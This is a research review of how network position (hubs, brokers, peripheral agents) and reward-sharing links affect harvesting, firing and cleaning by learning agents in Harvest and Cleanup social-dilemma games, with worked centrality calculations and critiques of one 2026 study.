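# Network position and cooperation among learning agents: hubs, brokers and peripheral agents in shared-resource games

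## Network positions, shared-resource games and learning agents

In a shared-resource game, each agent gains by taking more from a common stock or putting less into it, but every agent loses if they all do so. Fisheries, irrigation canals and groundwater are real examples. An agent is anything that observes its situation, chooses actions and receives a payoff. Researchers study these games using human volunteers, programs that learn by trial and error and, more recently, language models as agents.

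Agents in real groups are usually linked to only some of the others. A hub is an agent with many more links than most others in its network. A broker connects groups that have few or no other links between them. A peripheral agent has few links and is at the edge of the network. The question is whether these positions change how much an agent gathers, how often it attacks others and how much it contributes to something everybody uses.

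An agent's network position probably affects its behaviour in at least some cases. A hub's choices affect many other agents at once, and their choices affect the hub. A broker may learn things from one group that another group has not heard. A peripheral agent deals with only one or two contacts and can ignore everyone else. But we can't predict what each agent will do from these differences alone. Having many neighbours might make a hub generous, because it has more agents to look after, or greedy, because it has more to exploit. The outcome depends a good deal on what the links are for.

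### Three small games

A social dilemma is a game in which the choice that benefits each agent individually leaves the group worse off. The best-known example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives a version in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the partner gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player scores one point more by defecting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

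A public good is a benefit open to all that someone must pay to provide. Suppose four players hold 10 coins each, and a fund doubles whatever they put in and splits it equally among all four. Each player ends with 20 coins if everyone gives everything, but only 10 if nobody gives. However, each coin put in the fund returns only half a coin to the giver, so players do better individually by keeping their coins. If one player keeps all 10 while the other three give everything, that player ends with 25 and the givers end with 15 each.

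A common-pool resource is open to all and shrinks as people use it. Suppose four fishers share a lake of 40 fish. Each takes 5 or 10 in the first season, the remaining fish double, and the four split them equally in the second season. If all take 5, each ends with 15 fish. If all take 10, the lake is empty and each ends with 10. If one fisher takes 10 while the others take 5, that fisher ends with 17.5 and the others end with 12.5.

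In both the fund and the lake, an agent that doesn't cooperate gains one unit now and loses half a unit from its own later share. The two games differ in the behaviour that cooperation requires. The fund needs some agent to act at a loss to itself, while the lake needs every agent to stop doing something profitable. An agent that learns by trial and error therefore has to learn quite different things in the two games.

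### From payoff tables to gridworlds

Overfishing takes many actions and comes in degrees, and each fisher sees only part of what the others are doing. Because a payoff table with two choices omits these features, Leibo and colleagues introduced the sequential social dilemma, a game that runs over many time steps. In this game, "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies, which are the rules agents use to choose actions based on what they see. The long-run payoffs of those policies must satisfy the same kind of inequalities that make a payoff table a dilemma.

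In the Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each on a small grid. Each agent can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival for a while but earn no points directly. After 40 million training steps, agents used the beam often where apples regrew slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful. The researchers then matched aggressive policies against peaceful ones and recorded the average payoffs. Where these payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma.

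Leibo and colleagues also built a hunting game, Wolfpack, in which two wolves earn more by catching the prey together. Some versions of it had Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, as Gathering did, yet larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. These neural networks were tiny by current standards, but the finding is also relevant to network position, because an agent's position in a network may give it a reason to behave in a way it never learns.

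### Harvest and Cleanup

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, extended the idea to groups of five. Write c(n) for the average payoff of a cooperator when n players cooperate, and d(n) for that of a defector. Among N players there is a dilemma when three conditions hold:

- Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect: c(N) > d(0).
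- Cooperating in a fully cooperative group beats cooperating among defectors.
- Defectors earn more than cooperators when few players cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or in both cases.

Two of their gridworlds have become standard tests.

Harvest is the common-pool game. Five agents walk around a field, each seeing only a window of 15 by 15 squares, and every apple they collect is worth 1 point. An empty square regrows its apple with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two steps of it. The chance per time step is 0.05 with three or more apples nearby, 0.02 with two, 0.005 with one and zero with none, so a patch that the agents strip completely never recovers. At a steady 0.05 an apple takes 20 steps on average to come back, compared with 200 steps at 0.005, which is a fifth of the 1,000-step episode.

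Agents in Harvest can also fire a beam that takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from its target. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (Gao and Ventresca, 2026) places agents in networks and keeps these penalties. It calls the action FIRE and measures aggressiveness by the number of shots.

Cleanup is the public-goods game. Apples are again worth 1 point, but they grow in a field that depends on a separate aquifer. Waste builds up in the aquifer and slows apple regrowth until it stops. Each episode starts just past that point, so an agent has to clean the aquifer before any apples can grow. Cleaning earns no points, and while one agent cleans, the others can pick apples. Agents can use the fining beam here too.

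To check that both games are dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues restricted some agents to one strategy. In Harvest, they stopped these agents from picking apples where apples were sparse, and in Cleanup, they removed these agents' ability to clean. The resulting payoffs met the conditions above.

In Harvest, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) counts both taking the last apples in an area and firing at agents that have not defected as defection. Firing at an agent that is stripping a patch, however, may protect the stock for everyone, so a count of shots cannot distinguish aggression from enforcement. The interpretation of attacks also depends on what the beam does. *Gossip Agents* (2026) uses a version in which a hit removes the target for some steps instead of fining it. Agents there eventually learn to knock rivals out so that those remaining can live off the regrowth, and the apples last without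 any agent showing restraint.

Both games remain hard. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on extended versions with hidden rules that the models had to discover over five trials. Each team consisted of five copies of one model. In nearly every team, fewer agents did the cleaning as the trials went on, and every team exhausted the orchard. Claude Opus 5.5 kept its orchard going much longer than the others, until most of its agents concluded in their notes that holding back was not worthwhile because the rest would strip the trees anyway. The depletion is not in doubt, but three runs per model are too few to make the finer rankings reliable.

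These games have no network in their basic form. All the agents share one map and any of them can meet any other, so researchers who want to study network position have to add the links.

### Measuring position

The simplest measure is degree, the number of links an agent has. If aᵢⱼ is 1 when agents i and j have a link and 0 otherwise, the degree of i is

kᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

Betweenness counts how many shortest paths between other agents run through a given agent. For each pair s and t, let σₛₜ be the number of shortest paths between them and σₛₜ(i) the number of those that pass through i. Then

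bᵢ = Σ σₛₜ(i) / σₛₜ

where the sum covers every pair of other agents. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a network analysis of AI agents on the social site Moltbook, counts each pair once when links have no direction, and the figures below do the same. Counting each pair in both directions would double every value and leave the ranking alone.

Burt's constraint, named after the sociologist Ronald Burt, measures how redundant an agent's contacts are. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of i's links that goes to j, which is 1/kᵢ when all links count equally. In the form that Shvydun (2025), in *Zoo of Centralities*, gives,

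Cᵢ = Σⱼ (pᵢⱼ + Σₖ pᵢₖ pₖⱼ)²

where j runs over i's neighbours and k over i's other neighbours. The inner sum picks up indirect ties: if my friend k is also a friend of j, part of what I invest in k leads back to j. Constraint is high when an agent has few contacts or when its contacts have links to one another. Gao and Ventresca use one minus constraint as a measure of bridging capacity, so that a high number marks a broker.

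A small network shows how the measures can differ. Agents A, B and C form a triangle, and so do E, F and G. Agent D connects the two triangles, with one link to C and one to E.

| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | One minus constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| D (the broker) | 2 | 9 | 0.5 |
| C and E (the gateways) | 3 | 8 | 0.39 |
| A, B, F and G | 2 | 0 | about 0 |

Every path from one triangle to the other runs through D, so D lies between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of agents. C lies between its two triangle partners and the four agents on the far side, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. A lies between no pair, because the other agents can all reach each other without it.

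D splits its links evenly between two contacts that are not linked to each other, so its constraint is C_D = 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Agent C gives a third of its links to each of three contacts. A and B are also linked to each other, which raises each of their terms to (1/3 + 1/6)² = 0.25, while D adds (1/3)² = 0.11. C's constraint is therefore 0.61, and one minus constraint is 0.39. A's terms are (2/3)² for B and (3/4)² for C, which add up to 1.007, so one minus constraint is slightly below zero.

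The broker, D, is not a hub, because it has no more links than A and fewer than C. Strictly speaking, no agent in this network is a hub, since three links is not "many more" than two.

In a five-agent star, by contrast, a central agent is linked to four others, which are not linked to each other. The central agent has degree 4, betweenness 6 and one minus constraint 0.75, while each outer agent has 1, 0 and 0 respectively. The central agent is both hub and broker, so a result from a star alone cannot show whether the number of links or the bridging produced it.

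Constraint can also fail to distinguish an agent that connects separate groups from one that doesn't. When an agent's neighbours have no links among themselves, its constraint is one divided by its degree. Every agent in a ring of five therefore scores 0.5 on one minus constraint, the same as D, although a ring has no separate groups to connect. *Reassessing Constraint’s Meaning* argues that constraint is a poor measure of brokerage in general, because it mostly tracks simpler features of an agent's direct ties. Betweenness does distinguish D, which scores 9, from the agents in the ring, which score 1 each, but computing it requires a map of the whole network. It seems wise to look at both measures.

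### Structural holes

Interest in brokers comes largely from Burt's idea of the structural hole, a gap between groups that have few or no ties to each other. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) starts from the observation that opinion and behaviour vary less within groups than between them, so people with contacts in several groups know more of the alternatives. A review of the field, *Network Effects Research* (2021), attributes the broker's advantage to access to varied information and the ability to control what passes between groups.

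Both of these need links that carry messages or goods. If D's links to C and E carry neither, D learns nothing special and has nothing to withhold, however high its betweenness. So we can't generally expect brokers to do well in Harvest just because human brokers often do well at work.

### What a link does

Studies that draw the same diagram may mean different things by its lines.

In an interaction network, each agent plays with the agents it is linked to. If each link in the two-triangle network is a Prisoner's Dilemma, C plays three games per round and D plays two, so C can earn more in total just by playing more games.

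In an observation network, links represent who can see whose past actions. All seven agents might draw on one common fund while D can see only what C and E have done. An agent's position then affects which actions it can respond to and how many other agents can respond to its own.

In a reward-sharing network, links say whose reward is added to an agent's own during training. In the simplest setting of Gao and Ventresca's model, agent i learns from

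total rewardᵢ = own rewardᵢ + w × (sum of its neighbours' rewards)

where w is a weight. Take the five-agent star with w = 1. The central agent learns from the apples of all five agents, and an apple that a neighbour eats is worth as much to it as one it eats itself. An outer agent learns only from its own apples and those of the centre. The hub in this network is the agent with the broadest goal. It has no extra power over the others, and everyone still walks the same field and can fire at anyone. Reward-sharing can also run one way, so that many agents count a broker's reward as their own while the broker ignores theirs. That would push the broker's behaviour in the opposite direction.

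### Learning from reward and copying others

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from one's own reward. The agents of Leibo and colleagues keep an estimate Q(s,a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step they adjust it:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, γ sets how much future reward counts, and α sets the size of the adjustment. If the outcome is better than expected, the estimate rises and the agent takes that action more often. The formula includes other agents' earnings only if a reward-sharing link has added them to r.

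An imitating agent switches to a neighbour's strategy if the neighbour earned more than it did, even if it has never tried that strategy itself. An agent with many neighbours therefore has many potential copiers, an effect of position that is absent among pure reward learners. So a finding about hubs in an imitating population may not hold for reinforcement learners on the same network.

A third pattern is conditional cooperation, in which an agent cooperates more when more of its neighbours cooperated in the last round. The agent responds to what its neighbours did, regardless of what they earned.

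The same agents in the same network can also learn different behaviors depending on the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in a training run. Researchers repeat a run with several seeds to see whether a result recurs.

### An agent's own behaviour and its effect on others

Whether an agent's network position changes its behaviour is a separate question from whether it changes how much that behaviour affects other agents. A hub might cooperate exactly as often as a peripheral agent but do far more to raise or lower cooperation around it, because so many others see it or play with it. A peripheral agent might behave very oddly and have little effect on the others.

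Guo and colleagues tested five different models together in games without a network. In the cleaning game, Claude Opus 5.5 kept cleaning while two of the others nearly stopped. It earned far less than it had among copies of itself, but the mixed team gathered more apples than any single-model team except Claude's own. In the harvesting game, Claude soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard ran out as fast as it did for the weaker models' teams. One willing agent could sustain a public good but could not protect a common pool from four others, wherever it stood.

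No agent had a special position, so these differences came from the models. To isolate the effect of position, a researcher can instead place agents that start out identical and follow the same learning rule in different positions. If those in one position behave differently across repeated runs, the position is the likely cause. To measure an agent's effect on others, the researcher can fix its behaviour, move it from the edge of the network to the centre, and observe how the others behave.

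## Harvest: who takes the apples and who attacks

Gao and Ventresca's April 2026 study adds a network to Harvest without changing the game environment. All the agents share one grid, and a link only adds one agent's reward to the other's during training. Any difference in behavior between hubs and peripheral agents must therefore come from whose rewards each of them counts.

### Three ways to count other agents' rewards

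Let rᵢ be the reward that agent i earns in the game itself. During training it learns from

total rewardᵢ = rᵢ + α Σⱼ rⱼ + β Σₖ rₖ + ω Σₘ rₘ

where j runs over all of i's neighbours, k over the neighbours that form a triangle with i, and m over the neighbours on i's shortest path to the agent with the highest betweenness. The main experiments set one of the three weights to 1 and the others to 0:

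- In the neighbour variant (α = 1), an agent adds the rewards of everyone it has a link to.
- In the triangle variant (β = 1), it adds a neighbour's reward only if the two of them also have a neighbour in common.
- In the bridge variant (ω = 1), it adds a neighbour's reward only if that neighbour lies on its way to the highest-betweenness agent.

The House, one of the five-agent networks, is a square with a triangular roof. The two agents at the eaves have three links each, while the peak and the two floor corners have two each. In the neighbour variant, an eaves agent counts the peak, the other eaves agent and the floor corner below it. In the triangle variant, the peak and the eaves agents count one another, and the floor corners count only themselves.

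A star has no triangles, so in the triangle variant each agent counts only its own reward. In the bridge variant, each outer agent's path leads to the hub, so it counts the hub's reward. The hub is already there, so it has no path to follow and counts only its own reward. Depending on the variant, a hub can count the most other agents or be counted by the most.

The five-agent experiments used seven networks: the star, the House, a wheel (a star whose outer agents also form a ring), a ring, a complete network in which every agent is linked to every other, and two networks with two hubs. In the Bipartite network, both hubs are linked to the same three agents but not to each other. The Symmetric network adds a link between the hubs. Gao and Ventresca also trained groups of 7, 9 and 20 agents. The groups of 7 and 9 used the same field as the five-agent groups, which left fewer apples per agent,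 while the group of 20 had a larger field.

The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. Each combination of network and variant ran for 100 million steps with five random seeds. As usual, the FIRE action took 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target.

### Who gets the apples

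In the neighbour variant, the agent with the most links usually ended up with the fewest apples. The star's hub came last in all five seeds, and so did the pairs of hubs in the Bipartite and Symmetric networks. In the House, one of the eaves agents came last, though not the same one in every seed. The wheel was the least consistent, with its hub last in three seeds and second-last or in the middle in the other two. Gao and Ventresca point out that even the outer agents of a wheel count three of the four others as neighbours, so all five have nearly the same goal.

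This follows fairly directly from the formula. An apple is worth the same to the star's hub whoever eats it, so the hub can leave it on the tree, where it speeds up regrowth for the whole group. An outer agent gets nothing when another outer agent eats the apple, so it has good reason to hurry. Gao and Ventresca describe the hub as sacrificing its own benefit, but it gives up only apples, not any of the reward it learns from.

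A small harvest may also reflect laziness rather than restraint. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) trained seven PPO agents in a similar game called Commons Harvest and varied how much of its own reward each agent kept. Groups did best when agents still valued their own apples more than anyone else's. They suggest that a fully shared reward can produce "lazy" agents, because each agent has trouble telling what its own actions contributed. A restrained hub would spare the thin patches and pick from the dense ones, while a lazy hub would pick little anywhere. The amounts Gao and Ventresca report for each agent fit either description.

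In the triangle variant, the agents outside the triangle did best. The peak and eaves agents of the House leave apples on the tree for one another's benefit, but any agent can take those apples, including the floor corners, which count only their own rewards.

In the bridge variant, the agent with the highest betweenness gathered the most. The same was true in the nine-agent network, where the top two gatherers were the hub and a broker connecting two parts of the network. The broker benefits because agents whose path to the top agent passes through it also count the broker's reward.

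Collective reward depended on both the network and the variant. In the House, the measure of collective reward averaged about 112 in the neighbour variant, 81 in the bridge variant and 65 in the triangle variant. With 20 agents, the bridge variant did best (about 69), followed by the neighbour variant (58) and the triangle variant (48). Within the neighbour variant, results ranged from 27 in the crowded nine-agent network to 138 in the complete network, where everyone counts everyone. When Gao and Ventresca let an automatic search adjust all three weights during training in the House, the measure reached about 151, well above any single variant.

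### The bridging capacity index

Gao and Ventresca sum up the distribution of apples in one number, the bridging capacity index:

BCI = Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢ) × sᵢ

Here Cᵢ is Burt's constraint and sᵢ is agent i's share of all the apples. The index is the agents' average bridging capacity, weighted by how much each gathers. It is high when agents with non-redundant contacts take most of the apples.

In a ring or a complete network every agent has the same constraint, so the index stays at 0.5 or 0.234 whatever the agents do. Where a network has exactly two kinds of position, the index converts back into shares. In the Bipartite network, for instance, a hub has a bridging capacity of 2/3 and every other agent has 1/2. If the two hubs together take a share s, the index is 1/2 + s/6. The median in the neighbour variant was 0.525, which makes s 15%. The same arithmetic gives the hubs' shares in three other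 networks:

| Network (neighbour variant) | Number of hubs | Median index | Hubs' share of apples | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0.023 | 3% | 20% |
| Wheel | 1 | 0.339 | 13% | 20% |
| Bipartite | 2 | 0.525 | 15% | 40% |
| Symmetric | 2 | 0.228 | 9% | 40% |

The hubs took less than an equal share in all four networks, yet the index is near the bottom of its possible range in the star and near the top in the wheel. In the wheel, the outer agents are linked to each other, which makes the hub's contacts redundant and gives the hub the lowest bridging capacity in the network (0.306, against 0.344 for the outer agents). A high index in the wheel therefore means that the hub gathers little. Gao and Ventresca seem to be mistaken when they take it to mean that the agent in the bridging position gathers a large part of the apples.

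The House has a similar complication. Its floor corners have the highest bridging capacity, 0.5, against 0.44 at the eaves and 0.11 at the peak. In Harvest, the index for this network was highest in the triangle variant, which fits the floor corners taking the most apples there. They gained because they were outside the triangle and counted only themselves, not because of brokerage.

### Taking the star apart

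The star is where the index is most useful. The outer agents have a bridging capacity of zero and the hub has 0.75, so the index is simply 0.75 times the hub's share of apples. The 95% confidence intervals for the three variants convert to these shares:

- 2% to 5% in the neighbour variant, where the hub counts everyone's reward
- 19% to 21% in the triangle variant, where no links count
- 35% to 42% in the bridge variant, where the outer agents count the hub's reward and the hub counts only its own

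The outer agents have the same formula in the neighbour and bridge variants, and only the hub's differs. In the neighbour variant, an outer agent adds the reward of its only neighbour, the hub. In the bridge variant, it adds the reward of the neighbour on its path to the highest-betweenness agent, which is again the hub, with the same weight of 1. Between the triangle and bridge variants, only the outer agents' formula differs, because the hub counts only its own reward in both.

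| | Outer agents count only themselves | Outer agents also count the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Hub counts only itself | 20% (triangle variant) | 38% (bridge variant) |
| Hub counts everyone | not tested | 3% (neighbour variant) |

When no rewards flow along the links, the hub takes a fifth of the apples, the same share as with no network. If the outer agents add the hub's reward to their own, its share rises by about 18 percentage points, probably because they leave it more apples. If the hub then adds their rewards to its own as well, its share drops by about 35 points. The hub has four links in every case, which limits how many rewards it can add, but the direction in which rewards flow determines whether it gets the most apples or the fewest.

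The experiments did not test a hub that counts everyone's reward while the outer agents count only their own. That test would show whether the hub's low share depends at all on the outer agents counting its reward. Comparisons within the star isolate the effect of the reward formulas, because the map, the game and the diagram stay the same.

### Who fires, and when

Gao and Ventresca added up each agent's FIRE actions over three stages of training and averaged the sums across seeds. The early stage follows the initial random exploration and begins at 1 million steps. The middle stage runs until 60 million steps, and the settled stage covers the last 40 million. The stages differ in length, so the figures are good for comparing agents within a stage but not for comparing one stage with another. For the neighbour variant, the averages per agent are:

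| Network | Early: hubs / others | Middle: hubs / others | Settled: hubs / others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1.2 / 23.0 | 503 / 117 | 18.5 / 19.3 |
| Wheel | 1.2 / 2.8 | 46 / 26 | 16.6 / 7.3 |
| House | 2.1 / 4.3 | 58 / 51 | 19.9 / 9.7 |
| Bipartite | 1.1 / 5.0 | 171 / 42 | 7.3 / 4.5 |
| Symmetric | 0.6 / 3.6 | 163 / 41 | 14.4 / 7.5 |

Hubs were the most peaceful agents at first, but in most networks they went on to fire far more than the others. Their firing finally settled at a lower level, which was still about twice that of the other agents in every network except the star.

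The penalties for shooting explain the early stage. A hub that hits a neighbour loses 1 point for firing and another 50 because the formula adds the neighbour's loss to the hub's total. In the star, an outer agent that hits another outer agent loses only the 1 point. The hub therefore gets a much stronger signal that shooting is bad, and gets it immediately.

Degree only partly explains how often agents fire. In the settled stage, the peak of the House averaged 17.5 shots and the floor corners 5.2 and 6.5, although all three have two links. In the middle stage, one of the eaves agents fired less than any other agent in the House.

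In the triangle variant, triangle members learned to stop firing sooner than outsiders did. Later, one member typically fired about three times as often as the other two. In the settled stage, that member averaged 20.1 shots in the House, against 4.7 for the other two. The averages were almost the same in the nine-agent network (19.9 and 4.8) and lower in the seven-agent network (14.3 and 4.2). Outsiders averaged between 20 and 23 shots in all three networks.

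In the bridge variant, the hubs of the star and the wheel were the slowest to reduce their shooting early in training, but they ended up firing only 3.4 shots in the star and 1.6 in the wheel. The hub and the broker of the seven-agent network also fired few shots, at 2.1 and 1.6. In the nine-agent network, the hub fired 13.0 times and the broker 13.1, slightly above the average of 11.2 for the other agents, who ranged from 4.5 to 25.6. Gao and Ventresca suspect that food was so scarce with nine agents on a field meant for five that even the hub and the broker had to compete. Results from the 20-agent group, which had more room, could test this explanation, but they don't report that group's shots by position.

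Agents had mostly stopped shooting by the settled stage. Gao and Ventresca plot shot counts from this stage for the triangle and bridge variants on a scale that ends at 0.15. If these are shots per episode, which is how they recorded the data, the most aggressive agents fired no more than about once in seven episodes. Fines that rare can't directly explain why a hub's share varied between 3% and 38%.

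### Is the hub protecting the apples?

Gao and Ventresca interpret the hubs' later aggression as cooperation. In their account, a hub accepts a loss to fire at agents that are stripping the patches, because this protects the food of the agents whose rewards it counts. They describe firing by the star's outer agents as selfish competition. They treat the triangle variant the same way, calling the aggressive triangle member in the House an altruistic punisher at 20.1 shots and the outsiders selfish at 20.3. The counts are nearly identical, so the labels must depend mainly on whose rewards the shooter counts and how many apples it ends up with.

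Earlier studies have interpreted beam use in different ways. Leibo and colleagues classed frequent beam use in Gathering as defection because competition for apples was the only reason to use it. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a version of Harvest with the same penalties of 1 and 50 and presents the beam as a way to discourage free-riding. A third possibility is that agents use the beam to hold territory. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Leibo and colleagues gave the beam to only one agent in a group of twelve. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and gathered more apples than they did. Gao and Ventresca's hubs can't be doing this in the neighbour variant, since they gather the least, but the outsiders in the triangle variant could be.

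The beam in Gathering and in Perolat's game removes its target for a while, so the shooter gets the apples that the target would have eaten. A fine leaves the target next to the tree, so it helps the shooter or anyone else only if the target reacts by moving away or picking less. This is true whether the fine is used for selfish competition or protective punishment.

#### Whom did the hub hit?

The FIRE count includes every shot, whether or not it hits anyone, and doesn't show who was hit. Gao and Ventresca say they follow the rules of Hughes and colleagues, under which a missed shot carries no penalty. A hub could therefore learn that hits carry a large penalty and still fire often into empty space.

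*Gossip Agents* includes a measure missing here, one that distinguishes punishing greedy agents from shooting at random. In its version of Harvest, agents form opinions of one another. An observer gives an agent a bad mark for taking one of the last two apples in the observer's view or for shooting an agent in good standing. The measure is the fraction of beam uses that hit an agent with a bad reputation. It was highest when opinions spread to the whole group and lowest among agents with no reputations. Part of the increase is built in, because a bad reputation lowers an agent's own reward.

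Gao and Ventresca could recover part of this from data they already have. They recorded apples, shots and game reward for each agent in each episode. An agent's reward is its apples, minus 1 point for each shot it fired and 50 for each hit it took, so they could calculate how many times each agent was hit. These counts would show whether the agents that took the most apples were also hit the most, but not who shot them or what they were doing at the time.

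#### What a hit costs the hub

In the star, the wheel and the Symmetric network, a hub is linked to every other agent, so hitting any of them lowers the hub's total reward by 51. The shot can make up for this only by producing extra apples later. The agents discount future reward by 1% per step, so one extra apple at every later step, forever, would be worth about 99 points now. The hub therefore breaks even only if its shot gains the group about half an apple per step from then on. An empty square regrows an apple at most once every 20 steps on average, so the shot would have to keep about ten more squares regrowing at full speed, with agents there to pick the apples.

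A shot that saves a large patch from being stripped might do this, but most shots surely don't. A fine may also teach the target to behave better in future episodes, though the hub's learning rule does not credit the shot with that benefit.

Punishing an agent lowers a hub's total far less when the hub has no link to that agent. Each hub in the House network has one such agent, the floor corner diagonally opposite, and each hub in the Bipartite network has the other hub. Hitting that agent lowers the hub's total by only 1 point, so saving about one apple is enough to make up for it.

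Hughes and colleagues did get reinforcement learners to police Harvest, but they changed the reward so that policing benefited the agent doing it. Their agents lost reward whenever others were ahead of them. At the strongest setting, cutting another agent's lead by 1 point was worth 1.25 points to the shooter, so firing at a greedy agent raised the shooter's own reward almost at once. One such agent among five was enough to make the apples last. The group ate many more apples, although fines cancelled a large part of the gain. Gao and Ventresca's hub has the opposite incentive because it shares its target's loss.

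#### Evidence in favour

Some evidence still supports the protective reading. The star's hub hardly fires in the bridge variant, where it loses only 1 point for hitting another agent, and fires more in the neighbour variant, where it loses 51. If lost points alone determined its behaviour, it would fire less in the neighbour variant. A hub that fires to protect other agents' food would behave this way, because it has no stake in their food in the bridge variant.

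The hubs' high ranking in the settled stage also looks real. In every network except the star, at least one agent with the most links was among the two heaviest shooters in every seed. This is weak evidence in a network with two hubs, because chance alone would produce it in all five seeds about 17% of the time. The probability is 1% for the wheel, which has a single hub, and far lower for all of these networks together. Hubs in this variant therefore probably do end up firing more than other agents, though it is unknown what they fire at.

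#### Why only two of the five star runs?

The star is the exception. Gao and Ventresca say its hub learned to punish in two of the five seeds. In those two runs, the hub averaged 37.0 shots in the settled stage and the four outer agents together averaged 54.0. In the other three, the hub averaged 6.2 and the outer agents 93.0. The outer agents fired less in the runs where the hub fired more, so total shooting was almost the same, at 91 and 99.

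This could mean that the hub kept the outer agents in check, or that either the outer agents or the hub happened to be calmer in those two runs. Gao and Ventresca report that the three failed runs ended with the lowest collective reward of any network, which supports their account, but the comparison is between two runs and three. If position made no difference, the hub would still be the heaviest shooter in at least two of five runs about a quarter of the time.

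The large penalty for a hit can't fully explain the failures, because the wheel's hub faces the same penalty and was among the top two shooters every time. The difference between the two networks is in the outer agents. In the wheel, an outer agent loses 51 points if it hits any of its three neighbours, and it rarely fired early on. In the star, outer agents lose only 1 point for hitting each other, and they fired about eight times as often in the early stage. Each of those hits takes 51 points from the hub's total, whatever the hub does. A few extra apples from the hub's own well-aimed shot would be hard to detect among swings of that size.

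Hughes and colleagues note that the same problem with summed rewards gets worse as groups grow. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) measured it in teams of language-model agents. An estimate of each agent's own contribution had 0.41 times the noise of the shared reward in teams of three, and 0.09 times in teams of nine. In the teams of nine, agents that learned from this estimate did better than identical copies that learned from the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a less noisy signal brought no improvement. A hub that adds up five rewards falls between these two team sizes, so noise is a plausible cause of the failed runs, though nobody has tested this in the star.

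The outer agents' selfishness may matter as much as the hub's learning. In Commons Harvest, Willis and colleagues started from greedy policies and found that all their groups recovered only when each agent kept no more than about 29% of its own reward and split the rest among the other six, which is equivalent to valuing every other agent's apple at 0.4 of its own. The collective reward averaged 540 at a 29% share and 295 at 33%. The star's hub values the other agents by well more than this threshold requires, but each outer agent values only one other agent and ignores three. Four of the five harvesters therefore have no reason to leave apples for one another, and the hub would have to restrain them all by force.

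A direct test would be to retrain the star with the hub's beam switched off. If the apples last at least as long, the hub's shots were not protecting them. When Perolat and colleagues switched off the beam for a whole group in their game, the agents depleted the apples much more.

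## Cleanup: who cleans and who free-rides

Gao and Ventresca also trained agents in Cleanup, with the same networks and the same three reward variants as in Harvest. Here, agents help the group by cleaning the aquifer for no points rather than by holding back. Five agents with no network, learning only from their own rewards, averaged 3.02 points each at the end of training, compared with 48.31 in Harvest, so they can't have kept the aquifer clean for long.

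### The social contribution index

To see who does the work, Gao and Ventresca count how many times an agent uses the CLEAN action in an episode (E) and how many apples it collects (A). They combine the two counts in the social contribution index:

SCI = (E + ε) / (E + A + 2ε)

Here ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An agent that cleans 150 times and collects 50 apples scores 150/200 = 0.75. A pure cleaner scores 1 and a pure harvester scores 0.

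The index measures the balance between cleaning and eating, not the amount of either. An agent that cleans three times and eats one apple also scores 0.75, and an agent that does nothing scores 0.5. The index counts every CLEAN action, even one that hits no waste. Hughes and colleagues avoided this problem by counting the waste cells that each agent removed. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* also ignores cleaning beams fired outside the river. It adds a second measure, how often an agent enters the river while it can still see unharvested apples, which comes closer to measuring sacrifice.

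### Results by position

The mean scores at the end of training were:

| Network | Neighbour variant: best-connected agent | Bridge variant: highest-betweenness agent | Triangle variant: cleaners / harvesters inside triangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 0.007 | no triangles |
| House | 0.99 (at least one of the two eaves agents) | 0.011 | 0.999 / 0.007 |
| 7 agents | 0.998 | 0.032 | 0.998 / 0.024 |
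| 9 agents | 0.992 | 0.021 | 0.983 / 0.166 |

In the neighbour variant, where agents add the rewards of everyone they are linked to, the star's hub scored 1 in all five seeds. It cleaned but ate no apples. In the House, at least one of the two eaves agents became a cleaner in every seed, while the other cleaned in some seeds and only harvested in others.

In the bridge variant, each agent adds the reward of the neighbour on its path to the highest-betweenness agent. The highest-betweenness agent free-rode in every network. A score of 0.007 means roughly one CLEAN action for every 140 apples, and even 0.032 means only one for every 30. The other agents did the cleaning, but which of them cleaned followed no fixed pattern.

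In the triangle variant, some triangle members cleaned and others harvested, and the agents outside the triangles harvested without cleaning.

The bridging capacity index converts into shares of the apples in the same way as for Harvest. In the neighbour variant, the hubs' position cost them even more apples in Cleanup:

| Network (neighbour variant) | Hubs' share in Harvest | Hubs' share in Cleanup | Equal share |
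|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| Wheel | 13% | 3% | 20% |
| Bipartite | 15% | under 1% | 40% |
| Symmetric | 9% | 1% | 40% |

Agents with the same number of links did not all do equally well. The peak of the House and its two floor corners have two links each, but judging by the median index, the peak took about 36% to 43% of the apples, more than the average floor corner. This is probably because the floor corners count each other's rewards, so neither loses much when the other gets to an apple first. The peak counts only the eaves agents' rewards, and at least one of those agents is usually away cleaning.

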